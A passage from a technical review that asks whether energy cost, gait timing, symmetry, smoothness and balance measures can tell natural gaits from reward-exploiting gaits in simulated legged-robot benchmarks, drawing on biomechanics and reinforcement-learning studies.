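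### Do animals minimize energy?

In 1981 Donald Hoyt and C. Richard Taylor measured the oxygen use of small horses on a treadmill, including at speeds where the animals would normally have changed gait. Walking used more oxygen than trotting above a certain speed and less below it, and the horses preferred to switch gaits near that speed. Looking back on the work in 1985, Taylor wrote that horses moving freely along the ground also chose the most energy-efficient speeds within each gait.

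Taylor also reported that the minimum energy a horse used to cover a given distance was the same for the walk, the trot and the gallop. A horse's cost of transport at its preferred speeds therefore can't be used to identify its gait.

In 2006, Manoj Srinivasan and Andy Ruina modeled a biped as a point mass on two weightless legs that could lengthen and shorten. They used a computer to search for the movement that took the least work at a given speed and step length, without specifying walking or running in advance. The best solution was to vault over a stiff leg at low speeds, as people do when they walk, and to bounce from leg to leg at high speeds, as people do when they run.

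The step length had to be fixed because the model's weightless legs took no work to swing, so it could keep reducing its work by taking shorter and shorter steps. In simulated bodies too, the gait that uses the least energy depends on what the legs weigh and what the motors can do, and in the benchmarks neither matches an animal's.

Jessica Selinger and colleagues showed in 2015 that people adjust their walking gait to save energy. Volunteers wore powered braces that resisted the knee by an amount that depended on step frequency, so the frequency that used the least energy was higher or lower than each person's usual one. The volunteers shifted toward the new optimum within minutes, although it saved them less than 5 percent of their energy. This is stronger evidence than the horse data because the experimenters changed how much energy each step frequency required and saw people's gait change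 in response.

Other findings show that energy use is not the only factor in when animals change gait. Farley and Taylor (1991) found that horses switched from a trot to a gallop at a speed where trotting still used less energy. Horses carrying extra weight switched at a lower speed but at about the same peak force on the legs, which suggests that they were protecting their muscles and bones. In *Interstride variability triggers gait transitions in mammals and birds*, Granatosky (2019) studied nine species and found that energy savings did not predict when an animal changed gait. The animals seemed to switch when their strides were becoming irregular, which kept their movement rhythmic and stable.

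Even the trot is hard to explain by mechanical work alone. Usherwood (2019), in *An extension to the collisional model of the energetic cost of support*, notes that landing on two feet at nearly the same time appears to require a lot of work. An animal could avoid much of it by spreading out its footfalls, as some horses do in the tölt, a smooth running walk. Usherwood's explanation involves the body's resistance to pitching, and a simple work calculation that omitted this resistance would classify one of the most common mammalian gaits as wasteful.

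Animals tend to move in ways that use little energy, especially when they choose their own speed. This supports treating low energy use as one sign of a natural gait, but it doesn't show that a natural gait always uses the least energy of the gaits available.

### Typical costs for animals and robots

Steve Collins and colleagues estimated in 2005 that a walking person has a total cost of transport of about 0.2, compared with about 3.2 for Honda's ASIMO humanoid. The human figure includes food energy, and mechanical work alone comes to about 0.05 because muscles turn much of their fuel into heat. A simulator computes mechanical work, so comparing its result with an animal's oxygen use can introduce a fourfold error.

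Energy use per kilogram also depends on body size. Heglund and Taylor (1988), in *Speed Stride Frequency and Energy Cost Per Stride*, studied 16 species from 30-gram mice to 200-kilogram horses. At equivalent speeds, the energy used per kilogram differed sixfold between the smallest and largest animals. No single animal value can therefore serve as a cutoff for both a 14-kilogram cheetah and a 911-gram Ant.

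Published values for robots vary just as widely. The A1 values in the table are calculated from the energy per meter that Fu and colleagues report, assuming that the energy is in joules and the robot's mass is about 12 kg. The last two rows come from *Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which compares policies trained to use particular gaits.

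| Robot and gait | Cost of transport | Energy counted |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated Unitree Go2, trot | 0.28 | absolute joint work |
| Simulated Boston Dynamics Spot, trot | 0.29 | absolute joint work |
| Simulated ANYmal C, trot | 0.33 | absolute joint work |
| Simulated Go2, bound | 1.18 | absolute joint work |
| Physical Go2, trot | 0.73 | absolute joint work, from noisy sensors |
| Simulated A1, walk at about 0.35 m/s | 0.26 | signed joint work |
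| Simulated A1, trot at about 1 m/s | 0.35 | signed joint work |
| Simulated A1, bounce at about 1.4 m/s | 0.77 | signed joint work |
| Quadruped, trot at 2 m/s | 1.16 | joint power |
| Quadruped, pronk at 2 m/s | 1.08 | joint power |

The same Go2 policy has a cost of transport of 0.28 in simulation and 0.73 on the physical robot. Kordos and colleagues use the hardware figures only to compare policies, because the torque and speed estimates are noisy. Including the power used by the electronics would raise the figures further. The constant 42 watts in Mahankali and colleagues' formula adds 0.71 for a 12 kg robot moving at 0.5 m/s, but only 0.14 at 2.5 m/s. A new study can use a published value as a standard only if it counts energy in the same way and at a similar speed.

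### What energy terms do to learned gaits

If economical movement is natural movement, adding an energy term to the reward should produce natural gaits. Yu, Turk and Liu (2018) ran an early test of this with neural networks in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*. Their "energy" term was the overall size of the torques, so it measured effort rather than work. They gave the term more weight than usual, encouraged left-right symmetry, and supported the body with temporary outside forces during training. Without that support, the policies typically learned to stand still or fall slowly.

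The resulting gaits looked much more like animal movement than those of ordinary benchmark policies. Their biped walked at 1 m/s and ran at 5 m/s, although the reward mentioned neither gait. When they trained it with an ordinary algorithm and a quarter of the effort penalty, it moved jerkily and used about three times the torque. But the effort penalty didn't always lead to the same gait. Their quadruped learned either to trot or to gallop at 7 m/s, depending on the random seed, and the humanoid hopped when they made its legs much stronger.

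Fu and colleagues penalized signed mechanical work instead. They trained the simulated A1 separately at three target speeds, and it learned to walk at 0.375 m/s, trot at 0.9 m/s and bounce at 1.5 m/s. All three gaits transferred to the real robot. Policies trained without the energy term produced rapid foot tapping that could burn out real motors.

A control experiment by Fu and colleagues weakens the case for energy as a sufficient standard. Their successful policies had trained on slightly uneven ground. When the researchers kept the energy term but flattened the ground, all ten training runs ended in unnatural, unstable gaits. The MuJoCo benchmarks also use flat ground, so there is little reason to expect an energy penalty alone to fix their gaits.

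An energy penalty can also suppress the behavior a researcher wants. Mahankali and colleagues trained a simulated Go1 to run as fast as possible. It reached 2.12 m/s with no energy term, but only 1.37 to 1.64 m/s with each of eight fixed penalties. When they gave speed strict priority and let the algorithm save energy only where this did not slow the robot, it reached 2.86 m/s. A policy trained with the same method to follow speed commands galloped at top speed on the real robot. The policies trained without an energy penalty were fast in simulation, but the researchers considered their movements unsafe to try on hardware.

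Recent work has made the effect of an energy penalty easier to isolate. Kordos and colleagues trained the Go2 to follow speed commands over rough ground, with limits on its motors and posture but no reward terms for footfall or foot height. Without an energy penalty, the robot learned to bound. Adding the penalty led it to trot instead and cut its cost of transport by 76 percent. When the reward also included terms for how long each foot spent in the air and how many feet touched the ground together, the robot returned to bounding and its cost of transport rose from 0.28 to 0.43.

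This is good evidence that an energy penalty can select between workable gaits without a description of either one. The penalty didn't reproduce the full range of animal gaits, since the Go2 trotted even at low speeds, where a four-legged animal would walk. The researchers suggest this may be because they penalized energy per second rather than per meter.

Other recent systems set a limit on energy or use a separate controller to choose the gait. *ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets an explicit energy limit for a child-sized humanoid robot, which used 2.3 times less energy than a robot trained with ordinary reward terms. The robot also had to stay close to a reference motion, so its natural-looking walk can't be due to the energy limit alone. *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Issa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses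 one policy to move the joints and a slower one to adapt the gait and minimize cost of transport.

These engineers had good practical reasons to save energy, but a low cost of transport is weak evidence that a policy trained to achieve it moves as intended.

### When the cost is too low for the physics

Energy use most strongly indicates an exploit when a body moves with less energy than physics requires. That minimum depends on the run, because any energy the body gains, or loses to friction and impact, must come from the motors or from the energy it had at the start. No minimum cost of transport applies to every run, since a wheel can roll a long way on level ground using almost no energy.

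Suppose a HalfCheetah starts at rest and reaches 10 m/s within 10 meters:

1. Its energy of forward motion is ½ × 14 × 10², or 700 joules.
2. Falling from its starting height can release at most about 90 joules.
3. The springs in its joints start near their resting positions and hold about 5 joules at most.
4. The motors must therefore have supplied at least 605 joules of net work, even if nothing was lost along the way.

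If the recorded motor work is only 200 joules, the missing energy came from an error in the simulation. Signed work is the right measure here because absolute work also counts energy the motors removed, which could hide the shortage.

A researcher should do this calculation over short stretches as well as whole episodes. Over 500 meters, the 700 joules needed to reach top speed add only 0.01 to the cost of transport, so a brief burst of false energy would barely change the average.

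A policy with normal or high energy use may still be exploiting the simulator. When Kordos and colleagues removed the limits on motors and posture but kept the energy penalty, their Go2 learned to exploit inaccuracies in the simulator. Its cost of transport was 1.53, more than five times that of the trotting policy, so a search for suspiciously low energy use would have missed the exploit.

### Cheap slides and expensive sprints

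Loophole gaits are a harder case because they obey the physics. Sliding a body of weight Mg along level ground takes a force of μMg, where μ is the friction coefficient, so the cost of transport is at least about μ. HalfCheetah's model in Gymnasium gives both the body and the floor a coefficient of 0.4. A cheetah sliding on its back could have a cost of transport only a little above 0.4 if it pushed itself along efficiently. Rolling can have an even lower cost of transport, because the part of the body touching the ground doesn't have to slide.

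If a researcher counts any gait with a cost below 0.5 as natural, the A1's walk (0.26) and trot (0.35) pass, but so does the efficient slide. The A1's bounce fails at 0.77, although Fu and colleagues consider it the robot's version of a gallop. Raising the cutoff to 0.8 includes the bounce but also admits slides that are much less efficient.

Floor friction also affects whether a gait counts as natural. MuJoCo normally uses the higher of the two contacting surfaces' friction coefficients. The Control Suite copy of the cheetah leaves the floor at MuJoCo's default of 1, so a full slide there has a cost of transport of at least about 1 and fails both cutoffs. The same movement would count as natural in the other version.

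Comparing gaits at the same speed is fairer to sprints. Bertram and Gutmann (2009), in *Motions of the running horse and cheetah revisited*, point out that a galloping horse uses a lot of energy, but would use much more if it ran at that speed in other ways. By this standard, a HalfCheetah running at 10 m/s only has to use little energy compared with other ways of moving at that speed.

But the gait that uses the least energy at a given speed can still be strange. In *Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, pronking used less energy than trotting at both 1.5 and 2 m/s, and less than pacing and bounding at 2 m/s. A pronking animal springs off all four feet at once, as gazelles sometimes do when they see a predator. Few people would choose it as the model of ordinary running.

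Some evidence suggests that the gaits that use the least energy tend to be familiar ones. Robohub's *A robotic gait to save energy* describes a search for the most energy-efficient movements of simulated robots. The best bipeds walked at low speeds and ran at high speeds, and the best quadrupeds walked, trotted and galloped, although the robots differed substantially from animals in structure. This suggests that energy use could help identify natural gaits in robots with ordinary legs. But HalfCheetah has one front leg, one back leg and stiff springs in its joints, and nobody has shown that its most energy-efficient way of moving at 10 m/s is upright.

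### How energy does on the five tests

The table applies the five tests for a non-circular criterion to a cutoff on cost of transport and to the check for missing energy.

| Test | Cutoff on cost of transport | Check for missing energy |
|---|---|---|
| Uses none of the reward's terms | Partly passes: joint speed is new, but distance is in the reward and torque is in the control penalty | Partly passes: it uses speed and torque, but a higher return does not make a run pass |
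| Range comes from outside the policies under judgment | Partly passes: animal and robot values exist, but for different bodies and ways of counting energy | Passes: the limit comes from conservation of energy |
| Not used in training or selection | Passes for standard benchmark policies, fails for policies trained to save energy | Passes, unless a researcher has already discarded the runs that failed it |
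| Separates gaits of known status | Fails: an efficient slide can pass and a sprint can fail | Passes for exploits that create energy, but misses other exploits |
| Meaningful for the body | Partly passes: it has a value for any body that makes progress, but is unstable over very short distances | Passes for all five bodies |

A researcher could learn more about the cutoff from existing data. Kallinteris describes the policy in *Expert*, a public set of 1,000 HalfCheetah episodes, as very fast, with "a natural looking motion", but gives no measurement to support this. The recorded joint angles and actions are enough to calculate the policy's cost of transport. If it were much higher than that of a HalfCheetah sliding at the same speed, low energy use would be a poor guide to what people mean by a natural gait on this body. If it were lower, energy use would at least match one person's judgment,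 but the policy couldn't supply an independent cutoff because it learned its gait from the benchmark reward.

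## Do step timing, symmetry and smoothness separate them?

Two gaits can use the same energy per meter while the feet land in different patterns. Zoologists classify gaits by those patterns. Clinicians and roboticists also measure how evenly the left and right sides work and how smoothly the body moves. A researcher can calculate all three measures in a simulation without using the reward.

### Duty factor and relative phase

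Duty factor is the fraction of a stride that a foot spends on the ground. Relative phase is the delay between the landings of two feet, also as a fraction of a stride. Two feet that land together have a relative phase of 0, and two that alternate evenly have a relative phase of 0.5.

Duty factor can distinguish walking from running. When it is above 0.5, both feet are on the ground together for part of each stride, and when it is below 0.5, the body is briefly in the air between steps. Relative phase can't distinguish the two because people's feet alternate evenly in both.

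In the 1960s the zoologist Milton Hildebrand began plotting four-legged gaits on a diagram with the hind foot's duty factor on one axis and limb phase on the other. *Work minimization accounts for footfall phasing in slow quadrupedal gaits* defines limb phase as the fraction of a stride by which a forefoot lands after the hind foot on the same side. The table's ranges for the trot and pace come from *A Review of Biomechanical Gait Classification*, its duty factor for trotting rats from *Spinal control of locomotion before and after spinal cord injury*, and its values for the gallop from Lee and Harris (2018), *Linking Gait Dynamics to Mechanical Cost of Legged Locomotion*.

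| Gait | Phase between left and right feet | Limb phase | Duty factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human walk | 0.5 | does not apply | above 0.5 |
| Human run | 0.5 | does not apply | below 0.5 |
| Typical four-legged walk | 0.5 | about 0.25 | above 0.5 |
| Trot | 0.5 | 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.43 in rats |
| Pace | 0.5 | −0.06 to 0.06 | falls with speed |
| Gallop | 0.10 to 0.25 for hind feet, 0.10 to 0.35 for forefeet | depends on the type of gallop | falls with speed |

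The borders between gaits are partly conventional. According to *Human Quadrupeds, Primate Quadrupedalism, and Uner Tan Syndrome*, Hildebrand divided limb phase into eighths partly because a trained observer can see differences of 10 to 15 percentage points. The trot covers about one eighth of the scale. A simulated quadruped with a limb phase of 0.42 falls just outside the trot's range but moves almost like a trotting animal.

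Footfall timing also doesn't determine how the body moves over the feet. Lee and Harris note that birds can run with a duty factor above 0.5, and that an amble has the footfall timing of a walk but the speed of a fast trot.

### Measuring footfalls in a simulator

The observations in the MuJoCo tasks mostly consist of positions and velocities of the body and joints, as *Continuous Control With Ensemble Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients* (2021) describes. A researcher who wants foot contacts has to get them from the simulator:

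1. At each physics step, record a 1 for each foot that touches the floor and a 0 for each foot that doesn't.
2. Mark a landing wherever a foot's record changes from 0 to 1, and a liftoff wherever it changes from 1 to 0. Ignore contacts and gaps shorter than a limit chosen in advance, because a simulated foot can bounce slightly as it lands.
3. Time each stride, from one landing of a foot to its next.
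4. Divide the foot's time on the ground by the stride time to get the duty factor. Divide the delay before another foot's landing by the stride time to get the relative phase.

Suppose a Walker2d's right foot lands at physics step 0, lifts off at step 160 and lands again at step 400, while the left foot lands at step 200. Each physics step lasts 0.002 seconds, so the stride lasts 0.8 seconds. The right foot's duty factor is 0.4 and the relative phase is 0.5. If the left foot's duty factor is also 0.4, the walker is running.

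Phases wrap around, so an ordinary average over many strides can be misleading. If the two feet land 0.02 of a stride apart in a hop, but not always in the same order, the phase is 0.02 on some strides and 0.98 on others. When both orders are equally common, the average is 0.5, so the hop would be misclassified as a run.

HalfCheetah has a further timing problem because its policy acts only every 0.05 seconds. At the trotting rats' rate of about 4.5 strides per second, recording once per action would give only four or five entries per stride, too few to separate a trot from neighboring gaits on Hildebrand's diagram. Recording at every physics step, or every 0.01 seconds, would give about 22.

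Floor contacts by the rest of the body matter too. A HalfCheetah sliding on its back may never put a foot on the floor, so it has no stride to measure, but its torso touches the floor almost all the time. If the task description requires movement on the feet, this contact pattern is direct evidence of failure.

Duty factor and relative phase are both fractions of a stride, so they don't measure how long a stride lasts. A Walker2d that shakes its legs alternately 12 times a second can have the same values as one that walks. Stride frequency would distinguish the two, since even a trotting rat takes fewer than six strides a second, and larger animals generally take fewer still.

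### Two meanings of symmetry

Zoologists call a gait symmetrical if the left and right feet of each pair land half a stride apart. Walks, runs, trots and paces are symmetrical. Gallops and bounds are asymmetrical, and so is a kangaroo's hop, even though its hind legs move together.

Clinicians usually mean that the two sides have equal values. *Spatio-temporal gait parameters obtained from foot-worn inertial sensors are reliable* gives the most common formula, the symmetry index:

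SI = |X_L − X_R| / [0.5 × (X_L + X_R)] × 100%

Here X_L and X_R are the values of one measure, such as stance time, for the left and right legs. If a walker's left foot spends 0.3 seconds on the ground and its right foot spends 0.2, the index is 40 percent. Equal values give 0, and a leg that never touches the ground gives 200 percent.

On Walker2d, the symmetry index would detect the one-legged hop that PPO often learned. It would miss a two-footed hop, which also goes against the stated purpose of the second leg. Relative phase detects the two-footed hop because the feet land together instead of alternating.

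Natural movement doesn't require either kind of symmetry. Four-legged mammals usually switch to asymmetrical gaits at high speed, and the benchmarks reward speed, so a rule that left and right feet must alternate would reject a galloping Ant. Tasks can also call for uneven movement. Yu and colleagues trained a humanoid to walk with a 10 kg object in its right hand, and it moved its left side more vigorously to compensate. Even healthy people walk slightly unevenly. *Comparison of different symmetry indices for the quantification of dynamic joint angles* (Siebers, Alrawashdeh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the field has no commonly accepted reference values.

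A symmetrical gait can also be a poor one. Yu and colleagues calculated the symmetry index from each leg's average torque, with lower scores meaning more symmetry. Their jerky, high-torque biped scored 0.042, while a biped that used half the torque but trained without a symmetry term scored 0.113. Because the averages leave out timing, two legs that shake equally hard get a perfect score.

Asymmetry is more informative when nothing about the body or the task favors one side. *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control* (2024) trained a robot to turn while standing on two legs. With ordinary PPO, the robot kept one foot ahead of the other and shook badly. The right foot was in front in two training runs and behind in the third, which suggests that the side was determined by chance during training. Policies with built-in symmetry turned more evenly, and the best of them also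 tracked the commanded heading more accurately and had a lower cost of transport. This is good evidence that the uneven gait was worse, but not that it exploited the reward.

Symmetry is not evidence of an intended gait when it is built into the policy. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025) reports a perfect spatial symmetry score of 0.0 for a humanoid whose network must respond to mirrored situations with mirrored actions. With this design, a strange gait would get the same score.

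### One front leg, one back leg, or only one leg

HalfCheetah has no left and right feet to compare, so neither the symmetry index nor the distinction between symmetrical and asymmetrical gaits applies to it. It has a limb phase, the delay between its back and front feet, but the same value can correspond to different animal gaits.

If HalfCheetah's front foot lands half a stride after its back foot, the gait could be a trot or a bound. It is a trot if each simulated leg represents one leg of a pair and the missing leg would have alternated with it, and a bound if each represents both legs of a pair moving together. Similarly, a phase of 0, where both feet land at the same time, could be a pace or a pronk. The bound and pronk are closer mechanically, because HalfCheetah has no other legs to support it.

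Planar models with four legs have a milder version of the same ambiguity. In *An inelastic quadrupedal model discovers four-beat walking*, swapping the left and right forelegs doesn't change a gait's cost, so a pace can be relabeled as a trot.

Hopper has only one foot, so only duty factor and stride frequency apply. They can still test whether it meets its stated goal of making forward hops. With one leg, a duty factor below 1 means the body leaves the ground, while a hopper that shuffles without lifting its foot has a duty factor of 1. There are no one-legged animals from which to take a normal range for hopping, and kangaroos are only a rough guide because they hop on two legs and balance with a tail.

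### Measuring smoothness

In *On the analysis of movement smoothness*, Balasubramanian, Melendez-Calderon and colleagues (2015) define smooth movement as continuous movement, without repeated slowing and speeding up. They want a smoothness measure that doesn't depend on a movement's size or duration, so that clinicians can compare a large, slow reach with a small, quick one.

One such measure uses jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. For a movement with speed v(t), duration T and peak speed v_peak, the log dimensionless jerk is

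LDLJ = −ln[ (T³ / v_peak²) × ∫ (d²v/dt²)² dt ].

More negative values mean less smooth movement. The formula printed by Balasubramanian and colleagues raises duration to the fifth power, but the units cancel only with the third power. The fifth power is correct for versions that divide by length squared, such as the one in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*.

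Their preferred measure, spectral arc length, starts from the frequency spectrum of the speed, a curve that shows how much the speed varies at each frequency. An uneven movement produces more peaks and therefore a longer curve:

SPARC = −∫ √[ (1/ω_c)² + (dV̂/dω)² ] dω, from ω = 0 to ω_c.

V̂(ω) is the height of the spectrum at frequency ω, divided by its height at frequency zero. The calculation stops at ω_c, the lower of a fixed ceiling and the frequency above which V̂ stays below a small threshold.

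### A slow swing and a fast vibration

Two hypothetical Walker2d policies show what these measures detect. Both keep their legs straight and swing them alternately from hips 1.05 m above the ground, without slipping.

The first walker swings each leg 0.5 radians either way, 1.5 times a second. Each foot travels back about 1 meter in a third of a second, which moves the body at about 3.0 m/s. The second walker vibrates, swinging each leg only 0.0625 radians either way but 12 times a second. Each foot travels back 13 centimeters in 1/24 of a second, which moves the body at about 3.1 m/s. The vibrating walker therefore earns a slightly higher return.

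If the hip's angular velocity follows a sine wave, the formula simplifies to LDLJ = −ln[(2πn)⁴ / 2], where n is the number of cycles measured.

| Measure | Slow swing | Fast vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 3.0 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
| Peak hip velocity | 4.7 rad/s | 4.7 rad/s |
| Peak hip acceleration | 44 rad/s² | 355 rad/s² |
| LDLJ over two-thirds of a second | −6.7 | −15.0 |
| LDLJ over one cycle | −6.7 | −6.7 |

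The vibration is much less smooth when both policies are measured over the same two-thirds of a second. But Balasubramanian and colleagues advise dividing a rhythmic movement into parts and scoring each one separately. If each part is one full cycle, the two policies get identical scores, because the measure is designed not to depend on duration. This is useful for comparing patients, but it removes the main difference between a stride and a vibration.

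The measure works better when a tremor occurs during a normal stride. Adding a 12 Hz tremor of about a third of a degree to the slow swing lowers the swing's score from −6.7 to −10.2, even when measured over a single stride.

Spectral arc length could rank the two policies in the wrong order. In *SPARC*, Beck, Herman and colleagues (2018) set a frequency ceiling of 5 Hz for human walking, because healthy older adults usually take fewer than two steps per second. The calculation would leave out the vibration, which is above that ceiling, and could rate the shaking leg as smoother. Raising the ceiling would include the vibration, but the measure would still ignore duration, as it is designed to.

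Peak joint acceleration is a simpler and better measure for this purpose. It differs by a factor of eight between the two policies, no matter how the researcher divides the movement, but its normal range depends on the body's size and speed.

Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend spectral arc length mainly because sensor noise distorts jerk. That objection is weaker in a simulator, where positions have no sensor noise, but jerk scores also depend on the recording interval. The benchmarks hold each torque constant and then change it abruptly, which makes acceleration jump. Halving the recording interval doubles each jump's contribution to the integral. Two studies of the same policy could therefore report different scores unless they used the same interval.

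Normal values for smoothness are also scarce. Balasubramanian and colleagues give healthy scores of about −6 for log dimensionless jerk and −1.6 for spectral arc length, but only for arm reaching, and they warn against comparing scores from different tasks. In Beck and colleagues' study, healthy walkers' trunk acceleration averaged −5.17 on spectral arc length.

### Vibration in ordinary benchmark policies

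Robotics researchers often measure the smoothness of the policy's actions instead of the body's movement. In *DAMPER*, Ko, Goo and Hong (2026) calculated an oscillation score from the frequency spectrum of the actions, where a lower score means smoother control. They compared standard learning algorithms with versions that discourage abrupt changes in action, using five training runs for each.

Their own method reduced the score on all six tasks they tested. With the TD3 algorithm on Walker, the score fell from 1.94 to 0.35, while the return fell only 7 percent, from 4,596 to 4,275. On Ant, the score fell from 2.04 to 1.26, and the average return rose from 4,749 to 5,281. Policies with similar returns can therefore differ greatly in how much their actions oscillate.

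These results also suggest a way to test claims like Singha's that joint vibration is an exploit. If vibration produces most of a policy's speed, training the policy to act smoothly should greatly reduce its return. Return did not fall greatly on Walker or Ant, so most of the oscillation in those policies was probably a side effect of learning. Hopper is less clear, because its return fell 15 percent, from 3,604 to 3,078. The comparison is also indirect, since the smoother policies may have learned different gaits.

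Smoothness alone is a poor standard. In one variation, Ko and colleagues always added the full smoothing term, even when it worked against the reward. The resulting Hopper policies were the smoothest, with a smoothness score of 0.05, but their average return was only 317. A hopper that stood still would earn about three times as much, so these policies must usually have fallen early.

Smoothness also overlaps with the reward through the control cost. The overlap is small at Hopper's default control-cost weight of 0.001, but *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) raised the weight to 0.5 to encourage smoother actions. On a task with a heavy control penalty, a smoothness score would partly measure how well the policy had learned the reward.

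### Running on a spring

Footfalls and smoothness scores don't capture the motion of the body's center of mass, which differs between walking and running. In walking, the center of mass is highest at mid-stance, as it passes over the planted foot, while in running it is lowest then, because the leg has compressed under load.

The spring-mass model reduces running to a point mass on a weightless, springy leg. When the leg lands, the spring compresses and slows the body. It then extends and pushes the body forward and up into the air, and the leg swings forward for the next landing. The stiffness of the spring is

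k = k_rel × mg / r₀,

where m is the body's mass, g is gravitational acceleration and r₀ is hip height. The number k_rel has no units, so it can be compared across species. It is the peak force in body weights divided by the fraction by which the leg shortens. With a k_rel of 10.7, a leg that shortens by 20 percent pushes with 2.14 times body weight.

In *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples*, Ordonez-Apraez, Agudo and colleagues (2021) used that value to train two simulated robots, the two-legged Bolt and the four-legged Solo. They calculated how an ideal spring-mass runner would move at the desired speed. An episode ended if the robot's center of mass strayed too far from that path, and the reward encouraged only survival, low energy use and low torque. For comparison, they trained other policies that had to stay near the desired speed and the center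 of the track but could move up and down freely.

The constrained Solo learned to trot and the constrained Bolt learned to run, though nobody specified the order of their footfalls. The researchers judged that none of the unconstrained policies moved naturally. These policies took short, rapid steps on nearly straight legs, without a regular rhythm, and exploited errors in how the simulator handled friction. Yet their cost of transport was similar to or lower than that of the constrained policies, and they learned as quickly and stayed upright as reliably.

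This is strong evidence against using efficiency as the sole standard. The researchers attribute the straight legs to the simulated robots' lack of elastic muscles. An animal can recover some energy from a bent, springy leg, but these robots had to spend energy to hold up a bent leg. A gait that suits an animal may therefore be a poor choice for a simulated body, even when the physics is correct.

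The study is weaker evidence that the spring-mass model can identify exploits. The constrained policies were trained to follow the model, so they would be expected to fit it well, and the researchers judged naturalness mainly from videos. A fair test would measure how well the model fits policies that were not trained to follow it.

The spring-mass model also doesn't cover every natural gait. It suits running, trotting and hopping, but Lee and Harris explain that a galloping animal pushes forward while its body is falling and brakes while it is rising, the reverse of what the model predicts. A HalfCheetah at 10 m/s moves at a relative speed where mammals gallop, so a poor fit to the model would not show that its gait was an exploit.

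### Gaits on command

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Dynamic Quadrupedal Gaits*, trained one policy for the Unitree Go2 robot to trot, bound, half-bound and gallop on command. A half-bound keeps the hind feet together but staggers the forefeet. Each command specifies the robot's speed and each leg's phase, and the speed determines the intended duty factor. Apart from small random variations, the duty factor is 0.40 at a Froude number of 0.25 and 0.28 at a Froude number of 1.

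The reward penalizes a foot for pushing on the ground when it should be in the air, and for moving when it should be planted. It also penalizes differences in joint angles between legs that have the same phase. In a bound, this encourages the two hind legs to move alike. The joint-angle penalty has no effect on a gallop, because all four legs have different phases.

Their measure of gait consistency is based on the fraction of time that legs are on the ground when they should be in the air, or the reverse. In a simulated test at 0.5 m/s, this fraction was 0.07, so the legs matched the command 93 percent of the time. The number is meaningful because the researchers had specified a gait in advance. The standard benchmarks don't specify one.

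The full consistency score adds the difference in joint angles between matching legs. It was about 0.2 for the full method and 0.4 when training left out the joint-angle penalty. That comparison is partly circular, because the score includes the same difference that the penalty reduced. Cost of transport is better evidence, since the reward didn't include it directly. At 0.5 m/s it was 1.10 for the full method and 1.39 without the penalty.

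### Which measures suit which bodies

In the table below, "norms" means normal values exist for people or animals with a comparable arrangement of legs. "Rough norms" means the values come from substantially different bodies or movements. "Defined" means a researcher can calculate the measure but has no accepted normal range, and "neither" means the measure doesn't apply.

| Measure | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
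|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty factor | rough norms | defined | norms | rough norms | norms |
| Phase between left and right feet | neither | neither | norms | rough norms | norms |
| Limb phase | rough norms | neither | neither | rough norms | neither |
| Symmetry index | neither | neither | defined | defined | defined |
| LDLJ and SPARC | defined | defined | rough norms | defined | rough norms |
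| Oscillation of actions | defined | defined | defined | defined | defined |
| Fit to the spring-mass model | rough norms | rough norms | norms | rough norms | norms |

Walker2d and Humanoid have the best norms because they have two legs, like people. The Ant's legs are evenly spaced around a round torso, so a researcher has to use the direction of travel to decide which legs are in front. The closest animals may be lizards and salamanders, whose legs also stick out to the sides. Lee and Harris report that these animals don't use asymmetrical gaits, so the gallop of an upright mammal may be the wrong standard for an Ant.

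The body table covers only one of the five tests for a non-circular criterion. The measures mostly pass another, which is to use none of the reward's terms, though duty factor falls with speed, so it should be compared at similar Froude numbers. A further test is where a measure's normal range comes from. Duty factor, relative phase and the spring-mass model can take theirs from animals. The symmetry index and the smoothness measures do worse, because a study of benchmark policies would usually have to choose its own cutoff.

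The step timing, symmetry and smoothness measures all meet the requirement of not being used in training if the policies learned only from the standard benchmark reward, but not if the policies were trained with symmetry terms, smoothing or a spring-mass path.

Step timing, symmetry and smoothness each separate gaits known to be intended from those known to be unintended only in some cases. Relative phase between the legs distinguishes a two-footed hop from a walk but misses a vibration in which the legs alternate, which stride frequency or joint acceleration can catch. Even a correct measurement can lead to the wrong label. The HalfCheetah that Christiano and colleagues trained to move on one leg would fail any check that required both feet to contribute to the movement, although it was doing what the human judges wanted.

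## Do stability, changed physics and hardware limits expose exploits?

Footfall and smoothness measures depend on an idea of normal movement. Roboticists also judge a gait by whether the robot stays up, whether the gait still works when conditions change, and whether real motors could produce it. These three standards don't require a gait to resemble an animal's, so they might detect an exploit without penalizing strange-looking movement.

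### The zero moment point

The most common balance measure for walking robots starts from the forces under the feet. The center of pressure is the average position of the contact points, weighted by how hard the ground pushes up on each one:

z = Σ fᵢpᵢ / Σ fᵢ

Here pᵢ is the position of a contact point and fᵢ is the upward force there. If a foot touches the ground at the heel and at a toe 20 centimeters ahead, and the toe carries three-quarters of the load, the center of pressure is 15 centimeters ahead of the heel. The ground can push but not pull, so this point can't leave the support area, the smallest convex shape that contains all the contact points.

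While a supporting foot stays flat and still, the center of pressure is also the zero moment point, where the ground force alone balances the body's tendency to tip over. In *Why Should Robots in Unstructured Environments Perform a Dynamically Balanced Regular Gait?*, Vukobratović and Borovac (2009) treat this point's movement toward the edge of the foot as a warning that the robot is getting closer to tipping over that edge. They hold that once the foot starts to tip, the zero moment point no longer exists, although the center of pressure still does.

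This rules out many good gaits. A running body leaves the ground during each stride, and the formula then divides by zero. An Ant trotting on the tips of two legs has a support area barely wider than a line. Vukobratović and Borovac accept that a body can walk well without a zero moment point, as a ballerina does on tiptoe, but they expect such a gait to resist disturbances poorly. *Modeling and Control of Legged Robots*, a textbook chapter, calls the criterion very conservative and neither necessary nor sufficient for stable walking.

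### Margin of stability

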